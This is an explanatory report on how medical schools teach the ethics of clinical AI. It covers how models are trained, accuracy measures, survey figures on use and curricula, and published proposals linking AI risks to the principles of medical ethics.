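# Teaching medical students the ethics of clinical AI: topics, proposals and evidence

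## What is clinical AI, and why is its ethics now taught in medical schools?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to support or carry out tasks in patient care, such as diagnosis, risk prediction or note-writing. Some of it is built into hospital record systems and scanners, but doctors also use ordinary chatbots. Educators and professional bodies want future doctors to study the ethics of this software as well as how to use it. A tool that works well on average can still work badly for some patients, and a doctor who follows its advice may be unable to explain that advice to the patient.

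### How a model learns from past patients

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the broad name for computer systems that do tasks that normally take human thinking. *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines machine learning, a branch of AI, as a model picking up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, such as "sound an alarm if the heart rate passes 130."

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return as emergencies within 30 days of going home. It gathers the records of 50,000 past discharges. Each record contains inputs (age, diagnoses, blood results, earlier admissions) and a label ("readmitted" or "not readmitted"), which is the answer the model should learn to give. The records used for training are called the training data. The model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers set to more or less arbitrary values. The training program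 runs a record through the formula, compares the prediction with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors stop falling. Developers then test the model on records they had held back, because a model can fit its training data closely and still do poorly on new patients.

The model can learn only what the records contain, and a hospital's records depend on who its patients were and how staff treated them. Someone also had to choose the label. "Readmitted to this hospital" is easy to extract from a database, but it counts a patient who went to a different hospital, or who died at home, as a success. Much of the argument about algorithmic bias (systematic error in a model that disadvantages some groups of patients) concerns such gaps in records and labels.

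The readmission model is a risk score. It turns a patient's record into a number, such as a 12% chance of readmission, and a nurse might use it to decide which patients to call first. An image classifier assigns a category to a scan or photograph based on its pixels, usually after training on images that specialists have labelled. One use is stroke detection, for which *Generative AI in Academic Medicine* (2025) gives the product Viz.AI as an example. The report is a summary by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools in the US and Canada, of two surveys of its members.

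A large language model is an AI model that is trained on text and produces text. Most of its training needs no hand-written labels, because the next word in each passage serves as the label. A program hides that word, the model guesses it, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers. Developers then train the model further on worked tasks and on people's ratings of its answers. A common clinical use is to turn a recorded consultation into a draft note for the doctor to check. A risk score can be too high or too low, whereas a note can leave out an allergy or include a symptom the patient never mentioned, and still read fluently. McGrath and colleagues therefore treat checking a generated summary and using an imaging tool as different skills. They also want courses to drop the 2022 picture of language models as "stochastic parrots" that merely repeat probable words, and to base scepticism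 on the actual limits of current models.

### Three measures of accuracy

The claim that a classifier is "90% accurate" can mean several things, and the differences matter to patients. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, 50 of them have the disease, and the classifier flags some of the scans as suspicious.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 45 | 95 | 140 |
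| Model does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag (855 of 950, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease (45 of 140, or 32%). So about two in three flagged people do not have the disease, although sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

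This is because healthy people far outnumber sick ones, so wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces many false positives. In a specialist clinic where 500 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same model would flag 450 sick people and 50 healthy ones if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which raises its positive predictive value to 90%. A doctor reading a published accuracy figure therefore has to ask which patients the developers tested the model on.

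For a risk score, someone must also choose the cut-off above which the software raises an alert. A lower cut-off increases sensitivity and reduces specificity. Developers often summarise performance across all cut-offs with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. McGrath and colleagues expect students to interpret sensitivity, specificity and AUC without necessarily calculating them. Unfortunately, their examples don't include positive predictive value, which a doctor needs to judge how likely an alert is to be correct.

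### The four principles

Medical ethics teaching relies heavily on four principles that the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in the 1970s. Respect for autonomy means patients who are able to decide have the right to make informed choices about their own care. Beneficence means doctors should act for the patient's good. Non-maleficence means they should avoid causing harm. Justice means doctors and the health system should share benefits, burdens and risks fairly.

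Beauchamp and Childress did not rank the four principles, so a doctor has to weigh them case by case. For example, no formula can settle how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for each early diagnosis when choosing the cut-off for a risk score. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who need help, but it also sends more healthy people for tests that may hurt them.

### How a medical school decides what to teach

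An American medical degree usually takes four years. The preclinical part covers the sciences behind medicine, and the clinical part consists largely of clerkships, which are periods of supervised work in hospital departments and clinics. The AAMC (2026) follows this division in its questionnaire for graduating students, with one set of questions on subjects such as pharmacology and biostatistics and another on clerkships such as surgery and psychiatry. The division is not strict, and McGrath and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that 79% of US schools begin teaching physical examination within the first two months. In many other countries, students enter straight from secondary school and the degree takes five or six years. Specialist training, called residency in the US, comes after graduation.

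Schools plan backwards from competencies, which are abilities a learner must show in practice. An example might be "appraises the output of a diagnostic tool before acting on it". A competency is too broad for one lesson, so teachers break it into learning objectives, which are specific things a student should know or be able to do after a session. Objectives normally begin with a verb describing something an examiner can check. In one list of AI objectives that the AAMC hosts, learners are to "explain" terms such as "prompt", "describe" how generative AI and deep learning differ, and "discuss" the ethics of training algorithms.

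Outside bodies limit what a medical school may do. In the US, the Liaison Committee on Medical Education accredits programmes that lead to the MD degree, and a separate accreditor covers osteopathic schools, whose graduates receive the DO degree and practise as fully licensed doctors. Accreditors set broad standards and leave the timetable to the school, so a school that adds a subject has to take hours from older ones. National bodies can help by agreeing on what the subject should cover. For AI, the AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* describes a procedure that starts with a literature review and drafting by a volunteer working group, followed by focus groups and a modified Delphi process, in which a panel rates proposals over several rounds. The AAMC aimed to align the competencies with accreditation standards and release them in fall 2026, and the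 publication, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, is now on its site.

### Doctors and students already use it

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, has polled physicians on AI since 2023, when 38% used it in their work. The 2026 figure is 81%, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Nearly 1,700 physicians answered the 2026 survey in January and February, Fierce Healthcare reported in *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*.

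The 81% figure counts a doctor who has a chatbot condense a journal article the same as one who acts on a model's reading of a scan. The most common uses are summarising medical research and documenting care, and the average physician reports 2.3 uses in all. Still, the worries physicians report are largely ethical and legal. The AMA found that patient privacy and the patient-physician relationship were top concerns, that 88% of physicians feared a loss of skills, and that clear rules on liability (legal responsibility to compensate for harm) ranked first among the regulatory steps they wanted.

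Figures from other countries are patchier. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, a commercial analysis for drug marketers, reports that 92% of 1,165 physicians in seven countries use generative AI in clinical practice. *Artificial intelligence awareness, usage, and readiness among fellows* covers members of the West African College of Physicians who attended a meeting in Nigeria in October 2024. Of these, 84% knew of AI's potential in medicine but few used it clinically, though this may have changed considerably in the two years since.

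Many patients already consult AI on their own. OpenAI said in January 2026 that 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. McGrath and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of a "shadow" health system that clinicians must be ready to deal with.

Students seem to use AI about as much as practising doctors do, but the surveys are weak. Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, found that 88.7% of 177 US students had used the chatbot, but only 14 of the 188 schools they approached agreed to pass the survey on. *Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students* reported that 78.9% of respondents were users, with a response rate of 4.3%. Students interested in AI are presumably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so both figures may be too high. Use has very likely grown, though, since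 a 2023 survey of 415 US medical students, cited in *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, found that 52% used ChatGPT for schoolwork. In Shanghai, 428 students at seven schools reported using AI tools about five times a week on average, according to *Utilization of AI Among Medical Students and Development of AI Education Platforms*.

Most of this use is revision for exams, which raises questions of academic honesty more than of patient care. But *Experiences and Perceptions of Clinical and Graduate Medical Students Regarding AI*, a survey of 400 students in Syria, found that while 57% had used AI to study, 11.8% had used it to help write patient notes. Students who do this face problems of privacy and accuracy, whether or not a teacher has mentioned them. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, students who rated their understanding of AI as moderate or advanced were more likely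 to report cross-checking and editing ChatGPT's output than those who rated it as basic. This is a correlation between two self-reports, so it cannot establish that a course would change students' behaviour.

Students have wanted more teaching on AI for some time. *Bridging the AI-Literacy Gap in Health Care* cites an earlier survey of 4,596 medical, dental and veterinary students in 48 countries, in which 76.1% wanted more AI in their curricula and 75.3% reported limited knowledge and no AI courses. It also cites research on 3,018 medical students in Turkey, of whom only 6% felt competent to inform patients about AI's features and risks.

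### How many schools teach AI, and how many teach its ethics

The best count comes from a joint survey of medical schools by the AAMC and its osteopathic counterpart. In 2023, 88 of the 166 schools that responded (53%) had AI somewhere in the curriculum. In 2024, 140 of 182 did (77%), according to the AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025). The number of schools teaching it in required courses rose from 61 to 107. The response rate was high, at 88% in 2024, but only three Canadian schools took part, so the figures are in effect American.

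The 107 schools with required AI teaching were 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey, which dealt mainly with the academic year 2023–24. The share is probably higher now, but in late November 2026 the AAMC's *Curriculum Reports* page still listed no later report on AI. The AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* reports that speakers at the association's annual meeting on 7 November 2026 urged school leaders to change their teaching swiftly. By comparison, every school that answered a recent AAMC survey on nutrition has that subject in its required curriculum.

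A medical school that teaches AI may not teach AI ethics. It can count as teaching AI if it offers just one elective, or a practical class in using the tools. The AAMC's *Medical schools move from worrying about AI to teaching it* mentions a new elective on AI applications at George Washington University and sessions at the University of Virginia in which students use AI to diagnose fictitious patients. Either might include a good deal of ethics or none.

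When the AAMC asked about particular topics, 57 schools reported that their required curriculum covered the social, ethical and legal aspects of medical AI. That is 70% of the roughly 81 schools that answered the question, the figure given in the report, and 31% of all 182 respondents. The AAMC warns that a school which skipped the question may still teach the topic, so the true share is at least 31% and could be well above it. Ethics ranks high among the topics schools reported, just behind basic AI concepts (60 schools) and ahead of AI in care delivery (41). These figures don't cover how many hours a school spends on the subject or whether it examines students on it.

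Another AAMC survey, *Generative AI in Academic Medicine*, found that 74% of schools cover ethical use in their training on generative AI. This figure is easy to misread because it refers to user training, which includes workshops and introductory sessions for faculty and staff as well as students. A workshop on the proper use of Microsoft Copilot, for example, may not discuss patients at all. The same summary reports that 69% of schools have formal AI policies or guidelines for education, while the AAMC's curriculum survey found that 52% had no policy on appropriate use. The questions were worded differently and probably went to different offices, so the gap may mean little. Students may also not know their school's policy. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, a survey with just 49 respondents, 92% were unaware or unsure of their medical school's AI policy.

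Spain is further behind. *AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education* found that 16 of the country's 52 universities with a medical degree (30.8%) include AI in any explicit form, and 10 have a dedicated course. At the Autonomous University of Barcelona, the course is a three-credit elective.

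## Which ethical topics do the main proposals name, and how do they tie them to the values of medicine?

Only a few authors have set out in detail what a course on the ethics of clinical AI should contain. The main proposals, published between 2020 and 2024, grew from three ideas to twelve topics and seven principles. All of them refer to the four principles of medical ethics, but they differ on how a student should use a broad value, such as justice, to judge a particular piece of software.

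### Three counterparts to the four principles

McCoy, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *What do medical students actually need to know about artificial intelligence?*, compare AI to an MRI scanner. Doctors need to know when a scan is appropriate, how to read the result, where errors come from, and how to explain this to patients and colleagues, but they can order one without knowing the physics of particle spin. McCoy and colleagues expect the same of doctors who use AI.

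A result is hard to explain when it comes from a black-box model, which is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output because it is too complex or its maker keeps it secret. McCoy and colleagues don't think this excuses the doctor from explaining it. A patient may still ask where the result came from and why the doctor trusts it. The doctor may have to answer to obtain informed consent, which is a patient's voluntary agreement to care once they know what matters to the decision.

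McCoy and colleagues want students to learn fairness, accountability and transparency as the AI counterparts of the four principles. (A later review of their paper gives "responsibility" in place of accountability.) They don't say which of the three goes with which of the four. Fairness clearly belongs with justice. Transparency supports autonomy, because patients can't make an informed choice about something nobody will explain to them. Accountability, the duty to answer for a decision and its results, gives doctors and developers a reason to avoid harm. But none of the three corresponds to beneficence, since a hospital could use a model that is fair, well explained and properly supervised but doesn't benefit any patient.

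McCoy and colleagues leave students to connect ethical topics with the values of medicine in workshops, where AI experts and ethicists take them through cases. They also suggest adding an AI case to schools' existing workshops on ethical decisions. They expect doctors to act outside the consulting room too, by looking after patients' data and pressing for fair systems. They add that AI might reduce some of the existing bias in medicine, a point few later proposals discuss at length.

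### Six topics and their examples

A year later, Katznelson and Gerke (2021) published *The need for health AI ethics in medical school education*, which seems to be the first proposal to both focus on ethics and name specific content. They argue that today's students will help choose, evaluate and even design AI tools, and will do it badly without some training in ethics. They name six topics and want teachers to base case studies on real events.

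The first topic is informed consent. Katznelson and Gerke ask whether patients have a right to know when a doctor uses AI to decide on their treatment, and how much the doctor should say, for example about whether the developers trained the model on real patients' records or on artificial data. They connect these questions to autonomy but don't answer them. They think the answer depends on the tool, and that a future system that chose a patient's treatment entirely by itself might call for a specific consent.

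To illustrate bias, they imagine a Black patient with acral lentiginous melanoma, the most common melanoma in people with darker skin. The doctor misses it by trusting a screening tool trained mostly on pictures of white skin. They also cite a real program that American health systems used to identify patients with high health needs. It gave Black patients the same risk level as White patients who were much less sick, because its developers had used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Doctors who know about such errors can examine a tool before using it on patients, and some may join development teams and help prevent the errors.

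Their safety example is a chatbot that attributes a woman's heartburn to acid reflux and recommends an antacid. A trained doctor would know to rule out a heart attack immediately. They would teach this because patients already use such products on their own and will ask doctors which ones to trust. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review many of these apps and chatbots, and developers update them often, so a doctor's recommendation can go out of date.

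Katznelson and Gerke illustrate the topic of transparency with a black-box model. A new tool predicts that a patient will die within hours, but the doctor, who has limited experience of such patients, expects a much better outcome. The doctor can't find out how the tool reached its prediction. Should they tell the family about it? Would it matter if the tool had been right in most earlier cases? Katznelson and Gerke note that doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. By analogy, a doctor might reasonably use a black-box model if there is good evidence that it is accurate and reliable. They make an exception for allocating scarce resources such as donor organs, presumably because the patient who loses out has a strong claim to know why.

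Katznelson and Gerke use the lawsuit *Dinerstein v. Google* to illustrate privacy. In 2017 the University of Chicago Medical Center and Google announced that they would use machine learning to predict events such as readmissions. Matt Dinerstein, a patient, claimed that the hospital had given Google hundreds of thousands of records, including free-text notes and dates, without patients' express consent. Someone with other data about the same patients might be able to use those details to identify them. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2020 because Dinerstein had not demonstrated damages. Katznelson and Gerke take the dismissal as a sign of how little protection health data has.

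The last topic is the allocation of resources. Tammy Dobbs, a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of care a week under a state programme. In 2016 the state began to rely on an algorithm, and her allowance fell to 32 hours with no explanation of how the algorithm had reached that figure. Katznelson and Gerke worry that software can make such decisions invisible, so that doctors don't know there is anything to contest. The example doesn't depend on machine learning, since a simple scoring formula could have the same effect. Katznelson and Gerke also ask who will have access to AI tools if insurers won't pay for them.

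These examples are more useful to a teacher than a list of headings, but only those for bias, privacy and allocation include real events involving software. The examples for safety and transparency are imaginary, and consent has no worked case. Katznelson and Gerke name a principle only for consent (autonomy) and allocation (justice), although they expect students to know all four principles. None of their examples involves a model that writes notes or summarizes research for a doctor, which is what physicians now mostly use AI for.

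### Risks that remain when the tool works

Most of Katznelson and Gerke's examples involve a faulty tool or an organisation mishandling data. In *Readying Medical Students for Medical AI*, Quinn and Coghlan (2021) accept the six topics but list 24 issues in all. Several of the issues they add can arise even when the software performs well.

One topic is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite other evidence that should raise doubt. Users have good reason to trust a tool that is right 95 times in 100, which makes its five errors harder to catch. Another topic is skill erosion, in which doctors lose an ability because they no longer practise it. Most physicians in the AMA's survey feared this.

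Over-diagnosis differs from a false positive in that the patient does have the disease, but it would never have caused symptoms or shortened their life. Software that finds smaller and smaller tumours may therefore be accurate by every measure in the previous section and still expose people to surgery they didn't need.

Quinn and Coghlan also include accountability, information overload, cyber-security and human rights. They want students to consider what happens when people use AI incorrectly or abusively, and when they don't use it. Non-use is important to include because the proposals mostly discuss reasons for caution. If a hospital chose not to buy a well-tested tool that would have caught a patient's stroke, it needs to defend that choice too.

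No school could give each of 24 issues its own class. Quinn and Coghlan start from the fact that medical curricula are already overfull, and they propose teaching AI ethics inside the ethics courses that schools already have. Their plan has four steps:

1. Teachers decide on content by working out which ethical problems AI is likely to cause.
2. They fit this content into existing ethics lessons. A class on consent to surgery, for instance, could add a case in which software recommended the operation.
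3. The school teaches its ethics staff enough about the technology to explain the problems.
4. The staff teach the students, covering the technical background and the ethics together.

The plan's main attraction is speed, because a school that changes the content of existing lessons can avoid the slow accreditation work of restructuring a degree. It is much less disruptive than other plans from the same period, some of which called for rebuilding medical education around empathy and managing knowledge. The third step is its weak point, because nobody had tested whether an ethicist with a little technical training can teach this material well, and Quinn and Coghlan don't specify teaching methods.

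### Twelve publications, mostly opinion

*Teaching AI Ethics in Medical Education* (Weidener and Fischer, 2023) is a scoping review, a systematic search that maps what has been published on a question without pooling results. Weidener and Fischer searched four databases for publications from 2000 onwards and repeated the search in July 2023 to take account of ChatGPT. From well over a thousand records they kept 12 publications, all from 2018 or later.

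Eight of the 12 are commentaries, viewpoints or similar opinion pieces. The others are two literature reviews, a survey of students and a report on an online course. Only two, by Katznelson and Gerke and by Quinn and Coghlan, are mainly about teaching AI ethics. The rest recommend it while discussing AI education more generally, and four don't say what the ethics teaching should contain.

All 12 proposals recommend teaching the ethics of clinical AI. Half want students to learn about data protection, and five recommend teaching through cases. Four favour teaching the subject in the preclinical years, when schools usually teach ethics, and one favours the clinical years, when students can better picture the problems.

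This agreement is weaker than it looks because the 12 publications are not 12 independent judgements. Quinn and Coghlan adopted Katznelson and Gerke's six topics, and the two literature reviews summarise other people's recommendations. People who write about AI in medical education are also likely to think it deserves a place in the curriculum. The review is good evidence of which topics a small group of authors thought important, but it doesn't show that these topics cause patients the most harm or that teaching them makes better doctors. Weidener and Fischer themselves call for empirical studies.

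They also found that only one of the 12 publications defined AI ethics, so they wrote their own. They define "medical AI ethics" as applying ethical principles and standards to medical AI at every stage, from the first research to its use with patients. This covers much more than a doctor's use of a finished tool, which is why they later proposed that students think about how developers build these systems.

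*Promoting AI Competencies for Medical Students* (2024), a later scoping review covering work up to June 2024, found 18 studies of frameworks and 11 of instruction. The guidelines it found stress evaluation and ethics over coding.

### From twelve topics to seven principles

Weidener and Fischer argue in a second paper, *Proposing a Principle-Based Approach for Teaching AI Ethics in Medical Education* (2024), that a list of risks is the wrong foundation for a course. They begin by merging the earlier lists into 12 topics. Six are Katznelson and Gerke's, and the others are fairness, responsibility, empathy, liability, accountability and explainability (how well people can get an understandable and accurate account of why a model gave an output).

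They then take informed consent and show that it runs into the others. To consent properly, in their view, a patient needs to know:

- whether the tool is less accurate for people like them (bias);
- how it might go wrong, including false positives and false negatives (safety);
- how it arrives at its recommendations, which means the doctor has to understand this first (transparency);
- who can see their data and how the hospital protects it (privacy);
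- who is responsible if it makes a mistake (liability).

This is a lot to cover in a short appointment, and it goes further than Katznelson and Gerke, who left open whether the patient should be told about the AI at all. Weidener and Fischer use the list to argue that the topics overlap too much to teach separately. They also expect any list of risks to become outdated as the technology changes. Students who have learned principles should be able to apply them to tools developed after they graduate, and a school with little money can teach principles without buying the latest software.

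Their approach keeps the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress and adds efficiency, common good orientation and proportionality from public health ethics. They add these because medical ethics has traditionally focused on one doctor and one patient, whereas AI also affects costs, resources and whole populations. They use the COVID-19 pandemic as their main example of how decisions about one patient depend on what is available for everyone else.

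**Autonomy.** Patients should understand what the AI does, its limits and how it affects the decisions they face. Weidener and Fischer place eight of the 12 topics under autonomy: informed consent, bias, safety, privacy, transparency, explainability, allocation and fairness. They extend the principle to doctors, who should stay free to weigh the AI's output against their own expertise.

The topics tied to **beneficence** are bias, safety and transparency. Developers and doctors should judge a tool by whether it improves patients' quality of life as well as their clinical results. A recommendation that ignores a patient's social background and circumstances may do them little good even if it is technically correct.

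**Non-maleficence** covers safety, privacy, bias and transparency. AI can harm patients through misdiagnosis, bias or a data breach. The remedies are rigorous testing before use, monitoring afterwards and a commitment to fix any problems found.

**Justice.** Weidener and Fischer list bias, fairness and allocation under justice because unrepresentative training data can put some groups at a disadvantage and the cost of the technology can keep others from using it. They also include liability and accountability, arguing that the consequences of errors shouldn't fall mainly on vulnerable patients while developers and health care providers escape responsibility.

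**Efficiency.** Health systems have limited resources, so getting the most health out of them is a moral matter as well as an economic one. AI may help by making diagnosis faster and more precise, provided the data are good. The related topic is empathy, because a hospital that uses AI to speed everything up may treat patients less like people.

**Common good orientation** means that doctors should consider the health of the community as well as the patient in the room. AI could help find underserved groups, or widen the gap by favouring people who already have access to technology. Weidener and Fischer add that if biased tools or careless users harm patients, the public may lose trust in medical AI, reject it altogether and miss out on its benefits. The topics tied to this value are safety, transparency, allocation and responsibility.

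**Proportionality** means that the benefits of an intervention should justify its risks. For a diagnostic tool, this involves comparing its accuracy with the danger of misdiagnosis and over-reliance, for both the individual and the health system. Allocation, transparency and explainability fall under this principle.

The seven principles cover all 12 topics, but they don't remove the overlap that Weidener and Fischer complain about. Transparency comes under five of the seven principles, and bias, safety and allocation each come under four. The authors admit that their principles are also highly interconnected, and hope that this will encourage students to consider several sides of a problem at once.

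Some of the additions also contribute less than others. Weidener and Fischer already include weighing benefits against risks in non-maleficence, so proportionality mainly adds the benefits and risks to the population. Pursuing efficiency puts empathy at risk. The strongest reason to include the public health principles is that they reveal conflicts that the usual four can hide. A triage tool might save the most lives by giving a particular patient less care than that patient's own doctor would want. Justice is relevant here, but it doesn't make clear that the doctor now has duties to both the patient and the population.

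Weidener and Fischer acknowledge that their work is a theoretical analysis and that they tested nothing on students. They also note that the principles of public health ethics are less widely agreed on than the original four, and that cultures and health systems may apply them differently. They leave the learning objectives for others to write.

### Which value does each risk threaten?

The table below links the main risks to the values they threaten. "Stated" means the named authors make the link themselves, and "Inferred" means it follows from the meaning of the principle. The table relies mainly on Weidener and Fischer because they explain their reasoning for each principle, though Quinn and Coghlan also relate the six original topics to the pillars of medical ethics.

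| Risk | What it could look like | Value threatened | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent without enough information | A patient accepts a treatment without knowing that software recommended it | Autonomy | Stated by Katznelson and Gerke and Weidener and Fischer |
| Algorithmic bias | A screening tool misses cancers on darker skin | Justice, non-maleficence | Stated by Weidener and Fischer |
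| Unsafe advice | A chatbot treats a heart attack as heartburn | Non-maleficence | Stated by Weidener and Fischer |
| Black-box output | A doctor can't tell a family why a model predicts death | Autonomy | Stated by Weidener and Fischer |
| Loss of privacy | A company works out whose record it holds | Autonomy, non-maleficence | Stated by Weidener and Fischer |
| Unfair allocation | An algorithm cuts a disabled woman's hours of care | Justice | Stated by Katznelson and Gerke and Weidener and Fischer |
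| Unclear liability or accountability | Software contributes to an injury and nobody answers for it | Justice | Stated by Weidener and Fischer |
| Automation bias | A doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because the software disagrees | The doctor's autonomy, proportionality | Stated by Weidener and Fischer |
| | | Non-maleficence | Inferred |
| Skill erosion | A doctor can't read a scan when the software is down | Beneficence, non-maleficence | Inferred |
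| Over-diagnosis | A patient has surgery for a harmless tumour | Non-maleficence | Inferred |
| Loss of empathy | A hospital uses the time AI saves to shorten appointments | Beneficence | Inferred |
| Failure to use a good tool | A hospital does without software that would have caught a stroke | Beneficence | Inferred |

Most of the inferred links concern the issues that Quinn and Coghlan added. Automation bias, skill erosion and over-diagnosis all appear in Weidener and Fischer's 2023 review, but none is among the 12 topics in the 2024 paper, which mentions over-reliance only in passing. This is a gap because these problems are likely to matter more as the software improves and doctors come to depend on it.

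A table like this also makes the risks look separate, when reducing one can increase another. A hospital that wants to check a model for racial bias needs to know its patients' race, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk. Students need practice with such trade-offs, which they will not get from learning which principle goes with which risk.

### Can principles settle a case?

In Katznelson and Gerke's case of the dying patient, respect for autonomy is a reason to tell the family about the prediction, because they may want to say goodbye. Non-maleficence is a reason to withhold it, because it may be wrong and would cause great distress. Neither principle outranks the other, so the doctor still doesn't know what to do.

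Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, develops this objection for AI in general. By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on a set that closely resembles the four principles of medical ethics. He argues that this agreement is shallow. People can all endorse "fairness" while holding incompatible ideas of what it requires, and they discover the disagreement only when somebody has to build or use a particular system. Someone must turn the principle into a rule, and the rule into a requirement for that system. Each step involves a new ethical choice, and wide support for the principle doesn't justify that choice.

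Medicine has had the same problem, but Mittelstadt thinks it has four advantages over AI development. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal and professional obligation to put the patient's interests first. They have a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to new rules. They have ethics committees, professional boards and codes that turn broad values into everyday practice. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim.

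AI developers generally have none of this. They come from many fields, they work on everything from insurance to criminal sentencing, and those at private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. They may never see the people their decisions affect. Mittelstadt thinks codes of ethics are no substitute. He cites a study in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis in which codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

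Two parts of this argument apply to medical schools, but not all of it does. Medical students are joining the profession that has the advantages, and clinical AI often faces more regulation than other software. For example, Katznelson and Gerke describe how the FDA reviews some AI tools as medical devices, although many others are not reviewed.

The first concerns the company that makes the tool. A doctor can usually assume that a colleague who gives advice has a duty to the patient, but can't assume the same of the people who chose a model's training data or set its alert cut-off. So a student who learns the four principles as a code that everyone in the system follows will trust software too much. Weidener and Fischer say that developers should be responsible for their products, but don't explain in their principles what would make developers behave that way.

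Second, Mittelstadt notes that doctors rarely apply the principles directly when making decisions. They mostly rely on institutional policies and precedents from similar cases, which other people have worked out over decades. There are fewer policies and precedents for clinical AI, so students have to work out more of the ethics themselves.

The usual answer to this is to teach with cases. McCoy and colleagues recommend it, as do Katznelson and Gerke, and Weidener and Fischer want their principles taught alongside cases and simulations, such as the use of AI to decide who gets treated first in a pandemic. A case supplies the facts that a principle leaves out. With the dying patient, a class could ask how often the model has been right about similar patients, whether the patient's care would change if the family knew, and whether they had asked for a prognosis. The teacher can then change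 one fact at a time, and ask whether the doctor has to mention the prediction if the model has been right 19 times out of 20, or if the patient has a rare disease that was missing from its training data. Students learn which facts change their minds and can use the principles to explain why.

Mittelstadt would probably approve, since he calls for case studies of AI systems in use to give the principles specific meaning and set precedents. He objects to relying on principles alone, and none of the medical proposals does that. Principles can also be worth teaching even if they don't decide cases. A doctor who cares about autonomy will check that a patient has understood, rather than treat consent as paperwork that ends with a signature, and no rule can cover every situation in which that attitude matters.

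Still, the reply is only partly convincing. A discussion among 20 students doesn't set a precedent the way a hospital ethics committee or a court does. The students may agree on an answer and then start work in a hospital with a different policy, or with none. Good cases are also scarce. Weidener and Fischer criticised the literature in their review for recommending case-based teaching without providing enough examples. In 2023 they also knew of no research into whether teaching from the four principles and a list of expected risks works.

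### Do the four principles need reinterpreting?

In *Regulation and Ethical Frameworks for AI in Health Professions Education*, Ahmed and Khayal (2026) review 34 sources, most of them from 2020 to 2025. They report that authors consistently think the four principles need "radical reinterpretation" when applied to black-box models. The review covers AI used to train doctors and other health workers, such as AI tutors and automated marking, so only part of it concerns patient care.

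On autonomy, Ahmed and Khayal are mainly concerned with that of the professional. A student who relies on a diagnostic tool they can't question hands over their judgement to it, and may never develop the independence a doctor needs. Ahmed and Khayal want schools to favour tools that can explain their outputs, and to teach students to audit those outputs. Under non-maleficence, they add hallucination, in which a language model produces convincing but false facts or references. A student who learns a false fact this way may harm patients years later. On justice, they worry that rich medical schools will buy excellent AI tutors while poor ones go without.

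These concerns are serious, but they look more like new threats to familiar values than new meanings for them. A teacher can warn students about invented references without redefining "do no harm". The clearest change is to autonomy, which in medical ethics usually means the patient's right to choose. Weidener and Fischer also stretch it to include the doctor's freedom of judgement. This could mislead students, because a doctor's independence is valuable mainly when it helps patients. If a well-tested tool is more accurate than the doctor, insisting on the doctor's own view may be bad for the patient, and calling this "autonomy" makes it sound like a right. It would be clearer to defend the doctor's judgement under beneficence and non-maleficence, where evidence about whether the doctor or the tool makes fewer mistakes is directly relevant.

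The review also does not independently support the earlier proposals, because its 34 sources include Katznelson and Gerke's paper and Weidener and Fischer's 2024 paper. Ahmed and Khayal used conceptual papers like these to interpret risks, not to estimate how common those risks are, and they describe their own recommendations as theoretical.

They name all four principles but do not discuss beneficence separately. It is also the only principle without a counterpart in McCoy and colleagues' set. Weidener and Fischer include it, but the topics they teach under it are bias, safety and transparency, all of which concern what can go wrong. A student could learn every topic on these lists and never practise asking whether patients do better with a tool than without it.

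## What do competency lists require, and how far do experts and students agree?

Lists of AI competencies are meant to cover everything a medical student should know about AI. The longer ones include the question of whether a tool helps patients, but they tend to place it under the appraisal of evidence and keep the ethics section for topics such as bias, privacy and responsibility. The lists were compiled by interviewing experts, polling panels and merging earlier publications. They include the same main ethical topics, but are often vague about what a student should be able to do about each one.

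### From a topic to something a student can do

The most detailed list comes from *What Should the AI Era Doctor Know?*, a 2026 scoping review. The reviewers searched for publications up to 28 July 2025, kept 54 from 22 countries, and extracted 564 statements about what students should know or do. They sorted these into three levels: domains (subject areas too broad to assess), competencies and learning objectives.

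Take informed consent, which is only a topic in Katznelson and Gerke's proposal. In *What Should the AI Era Doctor Know?*, it belongs to the domain of law and regulation, under a competency called "Consent and Socio-legal Obligations". This competency has two learning objectives:

- Students explain what the law and ethics of consent require when AI is involved, including the doctor's need to describe AI-supported treatments, their risks and their limitations.
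- Students apply these obligations, so that patients are well informed and agree freely when a machine learning model supplies a prediction or recommendation.

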